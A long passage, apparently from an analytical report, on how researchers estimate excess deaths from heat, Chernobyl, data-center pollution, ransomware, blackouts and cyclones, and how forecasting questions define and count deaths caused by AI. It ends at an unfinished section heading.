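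Official figures may also be model predictions. UKHSA used modeling to produce its July estimate of 2,877 deaths in England from the May and June heat waves, according to Irish Examiner's *At least 35,000 excess deaths recorded in Europe's back-to-back heatwaves*. If death registrations lead to a correction as large as the one for 2025, that number could fall by half. A question that accepts "the official toll" should therefore specify whether a model-based interim figure counts.

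### Chernobyl: deaths that nobody can observe

Heat causes visible peaks in deaths, but most of the deaths that researchers attribute to the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident do not show up in any statistics. They cannot be seen there because researchers estimate them by multiplying a very small risk by a very large population.

Here is the calculation with round numbers. Radiation protection bodies assume a risk of fatal cancer of about 5% per sievert, the unit of radiation dose. Suppose 500 million people each receive an additional 0.5 millisieverts, less than most people get from natural sources in a year:

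500,000,000 × 0.0005 sieverts × 0.05 = 12,500 deaths

If a quarter of these people would die of cancer even without the radiation, that is 125 million deaths over the following decades. The 12,500 deaths from radiation add 0.01%. Changes in smoking or cancer treatment would have a far larger effect, so no baseline could be accurate enough to reveal the radiation deaths.

Published estimates for Chernobyl differ largely because they cover different populations. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, projected up to 4,000 deaths among the roughly 600,000 people with the highest exposure. WHO's *Health Effects of the Chernobyl Accident and Special Health Care Programmes* (2006) added about 5,000 among several million people in less contaminated areas of the three countries. *Estimates of the cancer burden in Europe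 from radioactive fallout from the Chernobyl accident* (Cardis et al., 2006) included most of Europe and projected about 16,000 deaths by 2065. *The Other Report on Chernobyl* (Fairlie and Sumner, 2006), written for a Green member of the European Parliament, put the worldwide total at 30,000 to 60,000.

All of these estimates use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that risk is proportional to dose, however small the dose. Much of the evidence for it comes from survivors of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, many of whom received far higher doses in an instant. Critics, including the French Academy of Sciences, argue that cells can repair the damage from low doses, so the model overestimates the risk. If doses below 1 millisievert were harmless, the calculation above would give zero deaths instead of 12,500.

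The best direct evidence against a high threshold comes from nuclear workers. *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation* (Richardson and colleagues, 2023) studied about 310,000 workers in France, the UK and the United States. It found that deaths from solid cancers rose with dose, even among workers with total doses below 100 milligrays, which for most of this radiation equals 100 millisieverts. This makes the linear model more plausible, but the workers' average dose was around 20 milligrays, some 40 times the half a millisievert in the example, and no study is large enough to test the model at a dose that low.

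For this reason, some of the bodies that use the linear model for safety rules won't use it to count deaths. The International Commission on Radiological Protection advises against calculating cancer deaths from trivial doses to large populations. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation declined to project total deaths among people who received low doses from Chernobyl, because it considered the uncertainties unacceptable. Those who do publish totals can reply that leaving these deaths out is also an assumption, because it treats them as zero.

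Some of Chernobyl's effects were easy to see. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, from the explosion or acute radiation sickness. By 2005, doctors had also diagnosed more than 6,000 thyroid cancers in people who were children or teenagers in the affected areas at the time of the accident, though only 15 of these patients had died of the disease. Thyroid cancer is normally so rare in young people that the increase was unmistakable.

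### Deaths from data-center pollution

Researchers already use this kind of calculation to estimate deaths linked to AI. Data centers draw electricity from power plants that burn coal and gas, and many have diesel generators for emergencies. The plants and generators release fine particles, as well as gases that form more of them in the air. *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024), first released as "The Unpaid Toll", estimates that pollution from US data centers caused 433 deaths in 2023. It projects 705 to 1,262 deaths in 2028, depending on how fast the industry grows.

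Their main inputs are:

- **Electricity use:** 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, and 325 to 580 in 2028.
- **Power-plant emissions:** If data centers use 5% of a region's electricity, they are responsible for 5% of the emissions from its power plants.
- **Generator emissions:** 10% of the amount that permits allow, based mainly on records from Virginia.
- **Spread of pollution:** COBRA, a screening model from the US Environmental Protection Agency, estimates how much pollution reaches each county.
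- **Risk of death:** An additional microgram of fine particles per cubic meter of air raises the death rate by about 0.6% on one published curve and 1.1% on another.

For example, if data centers add 0.01 micrograms per cubic meter to the air in a county with 10,000 deaths a year, the two curves give 0.6 and 1.1 additional deaths. Han and colleagues report a range of 320 to 546 deaths for 2023, with a midpoint of 433. The top of the range is 1.7 times the bottom, close to the ratio between the two curves, so the range mostly reflects the choice of curve. It leaves out uncertainty about emissions and where the pollution goes.

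The generator assumption matters little in normal conditions, when generators account for 32 of the 433 deaths. If generators ran up to their permitted limits during long power cuts, they would account for ten times as many deaths. A more serious objection is that, without data centers, grid operators would have turned down particular power plants, which could be dirtier or cleaner than average, rather than cutting every plant's output by the same percentage. COBRA's emissions data also reflect regulations as of May 2018. Han and colleagues acknowledge that this adds substantial uncertainty, and describe their results as a "first-order approximation", not observed deaths.

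The estimate also covers all data centers, including those that stream video or process bank payments, so it isn't a toll for AI alone. Even so, the projection for 2028 shows why anyone asking about deaths caused by AI should specify whether calculated pollution deaths count. If they do, and AI is responsible for most of the growth in computing, the toll could approach 1,000 a year without any accident or misuse.

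A later study, *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem of separating AI from other computing by looking at a single AI facility. It examined the gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. From April to July 2026, satellites measured about 49% more nitrogen dioxide above the area around the turbines than in the same months of the previous two years. The increase grew as the company added turbines, and it extended downwind. This is strong evidence that the turbines polluted the air, but the satellites could not measure deaths.

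Qiang and colleagues calculated the turbines' emissions from equipment data, ran them through an air-quality model, and estimated about 4.4 deaths a year. Using a newer exposure-response curve nearly doubled the estimate to 8.5. A second air-quality model, which assumed that the exhaust was released at ground level, gave 6.0. The first model gave 5.4 under the same assumption, so the choice of curve mattered much more than the choice of air-quality model. These estimates all leave out ozone, particles that the turbines emit directly, and the direct effects of nitrogen dioxide.

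In the main estimate, only half of the deaths occur within about 150 kilometers of the turbines, and 82% occur outside Mississippi. No death registry could reveal four additional deaths a year over such a large area.

The number also depends on what would otherwise have powered the data center. Based on Qiang and colleagues' figures, the turbines emit about twice as much nitrogen oxide per unit of electricity as the regional grid does when demand rises. If Colossus 2 had run on grid power, roughly half of these emissions would still have occurred, but at other power plants and upwind of other people. The estimate of 4.4 deaths compares the turbines with no power source at all, so the number of deaths due to choosing turbines over the grid is probably smaller.

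## Late and indirect deaths: comparing affected and unaffected groups

Researchers estimated deaths from the Southaven turbines using existing exposure-response curves fitted to air pollution data. Nobody has such a curve for a cyberattack or a chatbot. When the risk is unknown, researchers can compare people affected by an event with similar people who were not, and see whether deaths rose more in the affected group. This can reveal deaths that occur years after the event.

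### How the comparison works

Suppose a cyberattack disables the hospitals in one region but not in another:

| | Deaths in the month before | Deaths in the month after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacked region | 1,000 | 1,090 | 90 |
| Other region | 800 | 840 | 40 |

Deaths rose by 90 in the attacked region, but they also rose by 40 in the other, perhaps because of influenza. Subtracting the second increase from the first gives 90 − 40 = 50 deaths from the attack. Statisticians call this a difference-in-differences estimate. The regions can have different numbers of deaths to begin with, because a constant difference between them cancels out. Anything that affects both equally, such as a cold winter, also cancels out.

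The main assumption is that deaths in the two regions would have followed parallel trends without the attack. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but researchers can check whether deaths in the two regions moved together in earlier months. They also have to decide whether "parallel" means an equal change in the number of deaths or an equal percentage change. If influenza raises deaths by the same percentage everywhere, the 5% rise in the other region implies 1,050 expected deaths in the attacked one, and the estimated toll of the attack is 40 instead of 50.

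The method also assumes no spillover, meaning that the attack doesn't affect the other region. Suppose ambulances take patients from the attacked region to the other one, overcrowding its hospitals, and 10 people die there as a result. Without the attack, deaths there would have risen by only 30. The true toll is then 60 deaths in the attacked region plus 10 in the other, or 70, but the subtraction still gives 50.

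Finally, researchers have to know who was exposed. If some hospitals in the other region hid an attack of their own, the resulting deaths would lower the estimated toll when they should raise it.

### Ransomware in US hospitals

According to the health policy podcast Tradeoffs (2023), the health economist Hannah Neprash decided to study ransomware after hearing a ransom negotiator describe how attackers choose their victims. Their next target sounded impossible to predict. If so, hospitals could not prepare for an attack, and those that were not attacked would be a fair comparison group for those that were.

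*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked a list of attacks on hospitals from 2016 to 2021 to insurance claims from Medicare, the US public program that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. The study compared patients who were already in the hospital when an attack began with patients whose stays had started in the previous five weeks and ended before the attack. Including patients admitted after the attack would be misleading, because attacked hospitals send ambulances elsewhere and may end up with a different mix of patients.

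Patients who are still in the hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those whose stays have ended. To account for this, the researchers made the same comparison at unattacked hospitals in the same state. There, patients still in the hospital on the date of the attack were about 2.8 percentage points more likely to die during their stay than patients whose stays had ended. At attacked hospitals, the gap was about 4.0 points, which is about 1.2 points larger.

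After adjusting for how ill the patients were and what care they needed, Neprash and colleagues put the effect at 1.27 percentage points, a 34% increase over the average death rate of 3.74%. When they instead used hospitals that would be attacked at least five weeks later as the comparison group, they found a 38% increase.

The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 2.1 percentage points for the main estimate, or an increase of 11% to 57%. Leaving out the two largest attacks barely changes the estimate, but the interval then just includes zero. The evidence that attacks kill patients is therefore good but not overwhelming, and the size of the effect is uncertain.

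The comparison seems fair in other respects. Attacked hospitals were larger and already had a somewhat higher death rate, but constant differences like these cancel out in the comparison. Nothing the researchers measured in the week before an attack predicted its timing. They also left nearby hospitals out of the comparison group because these take in diverted patients. This was sensible because *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* found that an attack on one hospital can strain emergency departments nearby. When Neprash and colleagues examined nearby hospitals separately, they found no clear rise in deaths.

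An earlier version of the analysis estimated that ransomware killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021, according to the security vendor Paubox. In a working paper, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay estimated effects of 0.77 and 1.2 percentage points, smaller than the published ones. Dividing 42 by 0.77% and 67 by 1.2% gives about 5,500 patients in both cases, presumably the number in the hospital when an attack began. Applying the published effects to 5,500 patients gives 70 to 77 deaths, and the interval for the main estimate gives roughly 20 to 120.

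Even the higher numbers leave out many possible deaths. They exclude almost everyone under 65, people who arrived after the attack began, and people whose ambulance had to travel farther. They would also exclude a patient elsewhere who died after waiting too long for a blood test, as in the Synnovis case. The working paper found a smaller increase, of about 0.5 points, among patients admitted during the first week of an attack. According to the paper, this increase is harder to interpret because hospitals probably change which patients they admit.

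However, McGlave and colleagues found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days of leaving the hospital. The attack may have hastened deaths that would have occurred within weeks anyway, which is called mortality displacement. Or the effect may be harder to detect over 30 days because more patients die of other causes in that time.

A higher death rate in an affected group may predate the event, so the comparison needs to include the change over time. The WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 reduced admissions at infected English hospitals by about 6%, according to *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019). *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* found that hospitals affected by the attack also had higher mortality that year. But that analysis compares hospitals within a single year. A poorly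 run hospital might have both outdated computers and more deaths, and its death rate could have been just as high the year before.

### Power cuts

Hurricane Irma created a natural comparison in Florida, because about half of the nursing homes that did not evacuate lost power. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* (Skarha, Gordon and colleagues, 2021) compared 27,892 residents of homes that lost power with 26,203 residents of homes that kept it. In the homes without power, the odds of dying were 25% higher within seven days (95% confidence interval 5% to 48%) and 12% higher within 30 days (2% to 23%).

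Both groups experienced the same storm, so the study isolates the effect of the power cut better than a total for the hurricane could. But it compares the groups only after the storm, and it adjusts for the type and quality of the home but not for residents' age. In the homes that lost power, 46.7% of residents were 85 or over, compared with 43.5% in the other homes. This difference probably matters little, because even if residents aged 85 and over were twice as likely to die as younger ones, it would explain only about 2 of the 25 percentage points.

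There is also no sign that the early deaths were merely brought forward. If the death rate had returned to normal after the first week, the increase over 30 days would have been about 6%. The estimated increase was 12%, though 6% is well within its interval.

When a whole city loses power, there is no unaffected group within it to use for comparison. To study the blackout of August 14–15, 2003, Anderson and Bell (2012) therefore compared deaths in New York City with the number expected from data for 1987 to 2005, allowing for weather, season and long-term trends. They estimated about 90 excess deaths. Accidental deaths more than doubled, and deaths from disease rose by 25% (12% to 41%). By contrast, *The 2003 Northeast Blackout*, a five-year retrospective, reports at least 11 deaths across the affected parts of the United States and Canada.

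*Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* lists possible causes of the additional deaths, including stopped elevators, slow ambulances and closed pharmacies. Death certificates would rarely mention these causes.

The most recent large blackout cut power to mainland Spain and Portugal for about ten hours on April 28, 2025. Officials confirmed seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) used data from 2010 to 2024 to estimate expected deaths. The ranges below are 95% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals.

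| Counting window | Excess deaths in Spain | Excess deaths in Portugal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Day of the blackout | 14 (−59 to 80) | −32 (−71 to 4) |
| Three days | 167 (28 to 300) | 6 (−65 to 73) |
| Seven days | 72 (−202 to 319) | −19 (−154 to 94) |

The central estimate of deaths from the blackout in Spain is above 100 after three days, but not after one day or seven, so the answer to a question about whether it killed more than 100 people would depend on how many days were counted. Konstantinoudis and Riou suggest that the estimate falls after the third day because of mortality displacement, and add that the longer window includes noise from days the blackout hardly affected.

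The researchers conclude that deaths rose in Spain but not in Portugal. The claim about Portugal is too strong. Portugal has about 10 million people, so a blackout as deadly per person as Spain's would have caused roughly 40 deaths there, and the three-day interval includes that number.

Spain's mortality monitoring system gave a similar but weaker result. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, found 147 excess deaths over three days, with an interval of −35 to 330. They also calculated the three-day excess starting on each of 162 days in the spring of 2025 and five earlier years. The blackout's excess ranked twelfth, so the method produces an excess this large about 7% of the time. One of the two studies found the largest excess among people aged 65 to 84, while the other found it among those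 85 and over.

Some areas of Spain got power back hours before others, and comparing them might have answered the question. But there are no official local records of when power returned, so researchers don't know how long each person was without it. The blackout also interrupted the reporting of deaths to the monitoring system for several days. The missing reports arrived later, but a cyberattack that destroyed records could leave the count permanently incomplete.

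### Cyclone deaths over 14 years

These studies of hospitals and power cuts count deaths for about a month at most. In *Mortality caused by tropical cyclones in the United States*, Young and Hsiang (2024) looked for deaths up to 20 years after a storm. They studied the 501 hurricanes and tropical storms that affected the contiguous United States from 1930 to 2015. The official count averages 24 direct deaths per storm. Young and Hsiang estimate that the average storm caused 7,170 to 11,430 deaths over the following 172 months (about 14 years).

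They compared each state's monthly death rate after a storm with its usual rate, allowing for the season, temperature, the state's long-term trend and national conditions that month. Another storm often strikes before the effects of the last one have faded, so the model estimates a separate effect for every month after a storm, using the values that best fit the deaths following all the storms at once.

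The monthly effects are tiny. For every meter per second of wind, averaged over the whole state, the number of additional deaths per 100,000 people in month *x* after landfall is approximately:

0.0237 + 0.000535*x* − 0.0000039*x*²

The monthly effect peaks after almost six years at 0.042 deaths per 100,000 people for each meter per second of wind, then declines. The values for months 0 to 172 add up to 5.4. The average storm brings a statewide wind of 6.9 meters per second, so the total is about 37 deaths per 100,000 people.

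In a state of 5 million people, that is 1,850 deaths over 14 years, but never more than about 15 in a month. If 3,500 people normally die there each month, the storm adds at most about 0.4%, too little to notice in the state's figures. The toll reaches the thousands only because the researchers add up many months and a storm usually hits several states.

Young and Hsiang suggest five ways in which a storm could kill people years later:

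- Families spend their savings on repairs and have less left for healthcare.
- Younger relatives move away, leaving older people without support.
- State and local governments divert money from health services to rebuilding.
- Flooding spreads harmful chemicals, or ecological changes spread disease.
- Stress damages people's long-term health.

The study does not test any of these. It finds that about 36% of the additional deaths were from cardiovascular disease and 59% were in a residual category that includes diabetes, suicide and sudden infant death.

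To check the method, the researchers shuffled the storm records in four different ways, 1,000 times each, and ran the model again each time. The average estimated effect was zero, as it should be when the storm dates are wrong. The estimate from the real records was larger than nearly all of those from the shuffled ones, which is good evidence that the method does not routinely produce large effects by chance.

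However, shuffling cannot rule out a cause that coincided with the real storms. If health in some Southern states worsened for other reasons in the years after busy hurricane seasons, the model could attribute the extra deaths to the storms. To reduce this risk, the model fits a flexible curve to each state's long-term trend. But an effect that rises and falls over 14 years looks much like a trend, so the result depends heavily on how well the curve separates the two. Young and Hsiang report that simpler models failed at least one of their tests.

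The published range also understates the uncertainty because it covers different versions of the model but not statistical error. The standard error on the cumulative effect implies a 95% confidence interval from about one-third to 1.7 times the central estimate.

Some of the implications are hard to believe. If the estimates are right, storms account for a quarter of all infant deaths in the contiguous United States and 13% of all deaths in Florida. Almost all of those infants were conceived after the storm. Young and Hsiang say they first thought they had made a calculation error. They defend the estimates by pointing out that other research has found lasting economic damage from storms, and that early studies linked tobacco to disease before anyone understood the mechanism. But many independent studies later confirmed the harm from tobacco, and one study is not enough to establish a toll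 this large.

### How the window changes the toll

*Short-term excess mortality following tropical cyclones in the United States* (Parks, Kontis and colleagues, 2023) estimates excess deaths only for the month of a storm and the month after, using 16 Bayesian models and county death records from 1988 to 2019. The deadliest storm was Hurricane Katrina, with 1,491 excess deaths (credible interval 563 to 3,206), compared with an official figure of 1,170. The estimate for Hurricane Irma was about 1,200, compared with an official 97, but its interval of −381 to 2,662 includes zero. For Hurricane Andrew, the estimate for Florida was 40, slightly below the official 44.

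Parks and colleagues report about 18,700 excess deaths, 3,112 after hurricane-force winds and 15,590 after weaker ones. This is about 170 for each of the 109 storms that contributed data. But the total includes only counties and years in which the models gave at least a 95% probability that deaths had risen. After the weaker winds, there were 952 such cases and 1,232 in which the models gave at least a 95% probability that deaths had not risen. Leaving out those 1,232 cases makes the total too high as an estimate of the net change in deaths.

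An average of 170 deaths seems to contradict Young and Hsiang's thousands, but most of the gap comes from the counting window. The table applies the shape of their curve to their published range:

| Time since the storm | Share of the 172-month toll | Deaths from the average storm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 months | 1% | 60 to 100 |
| 1 year | 6% | 420 to 670 |
| 5 years | 39% | 2,800 to 4,400 |
| 10 years | 83% | 5,900 to 9,400 |
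| 172 months | 100% | 7,170 to 11,430 |

For the first two months, Young and Hsiang's estimate is the lower of the two. The studies cover different years and storms, so the comparison is rough, but they do not conflict over those months. Nearly all of Young and Hsiang's larger total comes from the years after that, for which Parks and colleagues have no evidence either way.

If Young and Hsiang are right, a question on whether an average storm killed more than 1,000 people would therefore resolve no after one year and yes after five. As with Hurricane Maria, the later answer would include more of the deaths but be less well established, because it would rest on a single disputed method.

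### When everyone is exposed at once

When an attack hits only some hospitals, researchers can compare them with the others, but they have no unaffected group when a chatbot becomes available everywhere on the same day. If suicides then rose nationally, researchers could only compare them with earlier years, and could not separate the chatbot's effect from that of a recession or other changes at the time.

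If a company launched an AI product in some countries months before others, researchers could use the later countries as a comparison group until their own launch. Neprash and colleagues used hospitals that were attacked later in the same way. But companies don't choose launch countries at random, so researchers would need to check that deaths had followed similar trends in both groups before the first launch. People in the later countries might also get early access through foreign accounts, which would be a form of spillover.

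The bigger problem is that the comparison ends once everyone has the product, so a three-month gap in access can reveal only deaths that occur within that period. If a chatbot slowly deepened people's isolation and some of them died two years later, both groups would have been using it for most of that time.

Researchers could also compare death rates in regions where people use a chatbot heavily with those in regions where they use it little. *Association between degree of exposure to the Hospital Value Based Purchasing Program* makes a similar comparison for a Medicare program that ties hospitals' payments to their performance. It compares hospitals with many Medicare patients, which had more money at stake, with hospitals that had few. It first checks whether death rates in the two groups had been following similar trends.

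Comparing regions with heavy and light chatbot use would measure only the additional effect of heavier use. If a chatbot raised suicides by 3% in heavy-use regions and 1% in light-use regions, the comparison would show a difference of 2 percentage points and miss the 1% increase that both share. To estimate the full toll, researchers would have to assume how the effect changes as use falls to zero.

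Comparing individual users creates a different problem, because people choose how much to use a chatbot. Distress may lead someone to use it more, so heavy users could have a higher suicide rate even if the chatbot had no effect or helped them. Regional comparisons reduce this problem but don't remove it, since regions with heavy use may differ in age, income or loneliness, which may also be changing over time.

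Even a perfect comparison could miss a substantial number of deaths. Suppose two groups of regions each normally have 10,000 suicides a year, and a chatbot causes 100 more (1%) in one group. The comparison uses four annual counts of about 10,000, one before and one after the chatbot's release in each group. If suicides vary only by chance, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √40,000, or about 390 deaths. The chatbot would have to cause almost four times as many deaths before the comparison could distinguish its effect from chance.

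## Deaths with several causes: what "caused by AI" can mean in a count

Even if a comparison showed that 1,000 more people had died where an AI system was in use, forecasters could disagree about whether AI caused 1,000 deaths. For example, the system may have given bad advice that a doctor followed, in a hospital that had cut the staff who might have noticed the mistake. People who write forecasting questions have dealt with such cases in several incompatible ways, and mortality data can settle only some of them.

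### How existing questions define an AI death

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has two questions about an event "precipitated by AI malfunction" before 2032. One requires at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the other requires 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. In both, the AI system has to behave unexpectedly, so a disaster that results from human orders or negligence does not count. In October 2025 forecasters put the chances at 80% and 40%, according to the page for a related Metaculus question about whether an AI cyberattack would be blamed for a costly infrastructure disaster (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023).

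An early draft of the question said only "precipitated by AI". One commenter in *What could small scale disasters from AI look like?*, a forum discussion of that draft, brought up MCAS, Boeing flight-control software that many people blame for more than 100 deaths. MCAS was not AI, but a future system with a small AI component could work reasonably well and still crash aircraft because engineers had integrated it badly into the larger design. The commenter wanted the question to distinguish this from a failure of the AI itself. Adding the word "malfunction" makes that distinction, but it also excludes deaths caused by people misusing an AI system that works.

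On Manifold, a website where people bet play money on predictions, the question *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* excludes incidents whose operators knew the risks and ignored them. A company that ignored clear warnings could therefore cause a disaster whose deaths would not count toward the million.

Other questions require AI to be a "primary cause". Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* uses the MIT AI Risk Initiative's definition of loss of life. It requires an official report, or a major news story about such a finding, stating that AI was "a primary cause" of at least 1,000 deaths in one incident or a clearly linked chain of incidents. Diffuse effects, such as a recommendation system that worsens mental health in general, don't count unless an investigation ties "a specific, countable death toll" mainly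 to that system. Traders put the chance at 73% in February 2026. The criteria don't specify whether a statistical estimate, such as 1,500 deaths with an interval from 800 to 2,200, would qualify as "countable".

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, wrote roughly 30 questions to get people to make predictions that could turn out to be wrong (Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*). One of them, which Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage caused by AI* quotes in full, is how many thousand deaths or billion dollars in damage an AI system will cause within three days. The AI has to be "the primary cause", which Carlini suggests interpreting as legally or morally at fault. If a bridge designed by an AI system collapses, the deaths count if no human reviewed the design, but not if an engineer reviewed it and signed off. The same people could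 die in both cases, so no mortality data could be used to distinguish them.

The Forecasting Research Institute has used a but-for test. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) defines human extinction as due to AI if it would have been at least extremely unlikely "but for" the substantial involvement of AI within the previous year. Another of its questions requires a large company to cause 1,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage, and a panel of experts to conclude that this would not have happened without the company's AI systems. If the one-year limit in the extinction definition were applied to a slow failure such as Carlini's bridge, it would exclude a collapse three years after the AI system finished the design.

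In its newest survey, from May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that an "AI-driven event" will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and 35% among the public (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

### Which tests a death toll can answer

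Different evidence would settle each of these tests:

| Causal test | Evidence that could settle it |
| --- | --- |
| An AI malfunction set off the event | A technical investigation, then a toll for the event |
| The event would not have happened but for AI | An investigation of the event, then a toll for it |
| The deaths would not have happened but for AI | Excess deaths, using a baseline that removes only the AI |
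| AI was a primary cause | Case-by-case review, or a rule for ranking causes |
| People widely attribute the event to AI | A review of official reports and news coverage |

The but-for test fits excess deaths best because both compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. But the usual baseline removes the whole event, including the parts that had nothing to do with AI.

Suppose a storm cuts off a city's power, and a faulty AI system controlling the grid makes the outage last ten days instead of four. The city has 100 more deaths than in a normal month. If a four-day outage would have killed 40 people, the AI system is responsible for the other 60 deaths. Calculating that number requires estimating how long the outage would have lasted without the fault, and how many people would have died in that shorter outage. Climate researchers did a similar calculation when they re-estimated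 heat deaths for a cooler summer.

Applying the test to the event gives a different answer. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 lost lives* requires that the incident "should not have happened if the AI wasn't involved". The storm would have cut the power anyway, so none of the deaths would count if the outage is treated as a single incident. If the AI system alone had caused the outage, all 100 would count. The toll could therefore be 0, 60 or 100, depending on the AI's role and on whether the test applies to the incident or to each death.

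### Shares that add up to 200%, or to zero

Even a carefully applied but-for test does not divide deaths among causes. Suppose an AI system recommends a dangerously high dose of a drug in a hospital that has stopped having pharmacists check prescriptions. One hundred patients die of overdoses. Either a correct recommendation or a pharmacist's check would have saved all of them.

In another hospital, 100 patients depend on ventilators. A faulty AI controller shuts the ventilators down at the same moment that a flood cuts off the electricity. Either problem alone would have killed all 100. The table shows the number of deaths under each combination of causes:

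| Case | Neither cause | AI fault only | Other cause only | Both causes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overdoses: AI fault and no pharmacist's check | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Ventilators: AI fault and flood | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the overdose case, removing the AI fault would prevent all 100 deaths, so its attributable fraction is 100%. Restoring the pharmacist's check would also prevent all 100, so the attributable fraction for the missing check is 100% too. The fractions add up to 200% because each measures the share of deaths that removing one cause would prevent, and here both remedies would save the same people. A question about deaths from AI and another about deaths from cuts to hospital staff could both correctly resolve yes, but it would be wrong to add the two tolls and report 200 deaths.

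In the ventilator case, removing only the AI fault would save nobody, because the flood would still cut the power, and removing only the flood would save nobody either. The but-for test therefore assigns zero deaths to each cause, even though 100 people died and a comparison with a normal day would count them all as excess deaths. American courts often handle such cases by asking whether each cause was a "substantial factor". This test makes each cause responsible for all 100 deaths, so the shares again add up to 200%.

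The overdoses are also hard to classify under the malfunction test. The AI system malfunctioned, but someone could argue that the hospital was negligent to remove the check, and Metaculus doesn't count disasters due to negligence.

The same overlap affects forecasts of much larger disasters. In the 2026 survey, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that forecasters who gave AI a high share thought it was becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that it was hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others considered the main non-AI risks substantial on their own.

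Part of this disagreement may be about the causal test. If an AI system's error set off a nuclear war, AI and nuclear weapons could each be necessary for nearly all of the deaths. A forecaster who applies a but-for test could then give AI a share close to 100% without reducing the share for nuclear weapons. The institute's summary does not make clear which test the institute intended, since it calls the catastrophe "directly caused by AI" in one place and "AI-related" in others.

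Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) avoids some of the overlap by asking whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will result principally from AI. Forecasters put the chance at 30% in March 2025. The word "principally" limits double counting but, like "primary cause", requires someone to rank the causes.

### Dividing the deaths among causes

Epidemiologists have methods for dividing deaths among several causes so that the shares add up to the total. In one, the sequential attributable fraction, they hypothetically remove the causes in a chosen order and attribute to each the additional deaths that its removal would prevent.

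Suppose 1,000 people normally die each month in a region's hospitals. A faulty AI system for prioritizing patients would raise that number to 1,040 on its own, and a shortage of nurses would raise it to 1,020 on its own. If the hospitals have both problems in the same month, 1,120 people die, because tired nurses miss more of the system's mistakes. The excess is 120 deaths.

| Order of removal | Credited to the AI fault | Credited to the shortage |
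| --- | --- | --- |
| AI fault first | 1,120 − 1,020 = 100 | 1,020 − 1,000 = 20 |
| Shortage first | 1,040 − 1,000 = 40 | 1,120 − 1,040 = 80 |
| Average of the two | 70 | 50 |

Both orders account for all 120 deaths, but which cause looks worse depends on the order. Averaging each cause's share over every possible order gives its average attributable fraction. This applies the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. The method also works in the two hospital cases above, assigning 50 deaths to each cause in both.

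Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets a few reasonable conditions, including that the shares add up to the total, causes with identical effects get equal shares, and a cause that makes no difference gets nothing. But these conditions define a fair division, and no observation of patients could show that the AI fault killed 70 people rather than 100. If the hospitals want to know how many deaths they would have avoided by switching off the AI system that month, the answer is 100, not the average.

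The average also depends on how finely the analyst divides the causes. Suppose a nurse in the overdose case had switched off an alarm that would have saved everyone. With three necessary causes instead of two, the AI fault's share drops from 50 deaths to about 33, even though the AI system and the patients are the same. A company could therefore reduce the number of deaths attributed to it by persuading investigators to list more causes.

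The average is also hard to calculate, because it requires estimating deaths under every combination of causes, including combinations that never occurred. Each added cause doubles the number of combinations, so ten causes have 1,024. For most disasters nobody could estimate all these death tolls from data, so a forecasting question that used Shapley values would depend heavily on a model.

### Making "primary cause" countable

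None of these numbers identifies a primary cause. In the example with the nurses, the AI fault ranks first or second depending on which cause is removed first. There is no population measure of the "primary" cause of deaths, so a question about it needs either a rule for ranking causes or people to judge the cases.

One simple ranking rule would treat AI as the primary cause whenever its average share is the largest. Statisticians already rank causes on death certificates by tabulating each death under the condition that started the sequence leading to death. But applying their rule to events would favor the earliest cause. In the overdose case, the hospital might have stopped the pharmacists' checks years before the AI system made its mistake, and the rule would then assign the AI system no deaths.

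Alternatively, experts can review a random sample of the deaths. Suppose 5,000 deaths might qualify and a panel reviews 200 of them. If it finds that AI was the primary cause in 50, or 25%, the estimate for the whole group is 1,250. The 95% confidence interval is about 950 to 1,550, so even a review this large would not firmly establish that the toll passed 1,000. The interval also doesn't account for any disagreement among reviewers about what "primary" means.

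Small differences in wording would affect such a review. The Manifold market based on MIT's definition requires "a primary cause", which allows for several, but Carlini's "the primary cause" suggests only one. A panel could accept the overdoses under the first wording and reject them under the second, because the AI fault and the missing check were equally important.

Some question writers postpone deciding which deaths count. Traders on one Manifold market bet on whether more than a year will pass between the 100th death from "agentic" AI and the first disaster that kills a billion people, but the list of deaths and the method are "TBD". A commenter asked whether 100 deaths from AI medical errors over months or years would be enough. Without a method, traders can't know whether hospital errors would count or only something much more dramatic.

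### The probability that one death was due to AI

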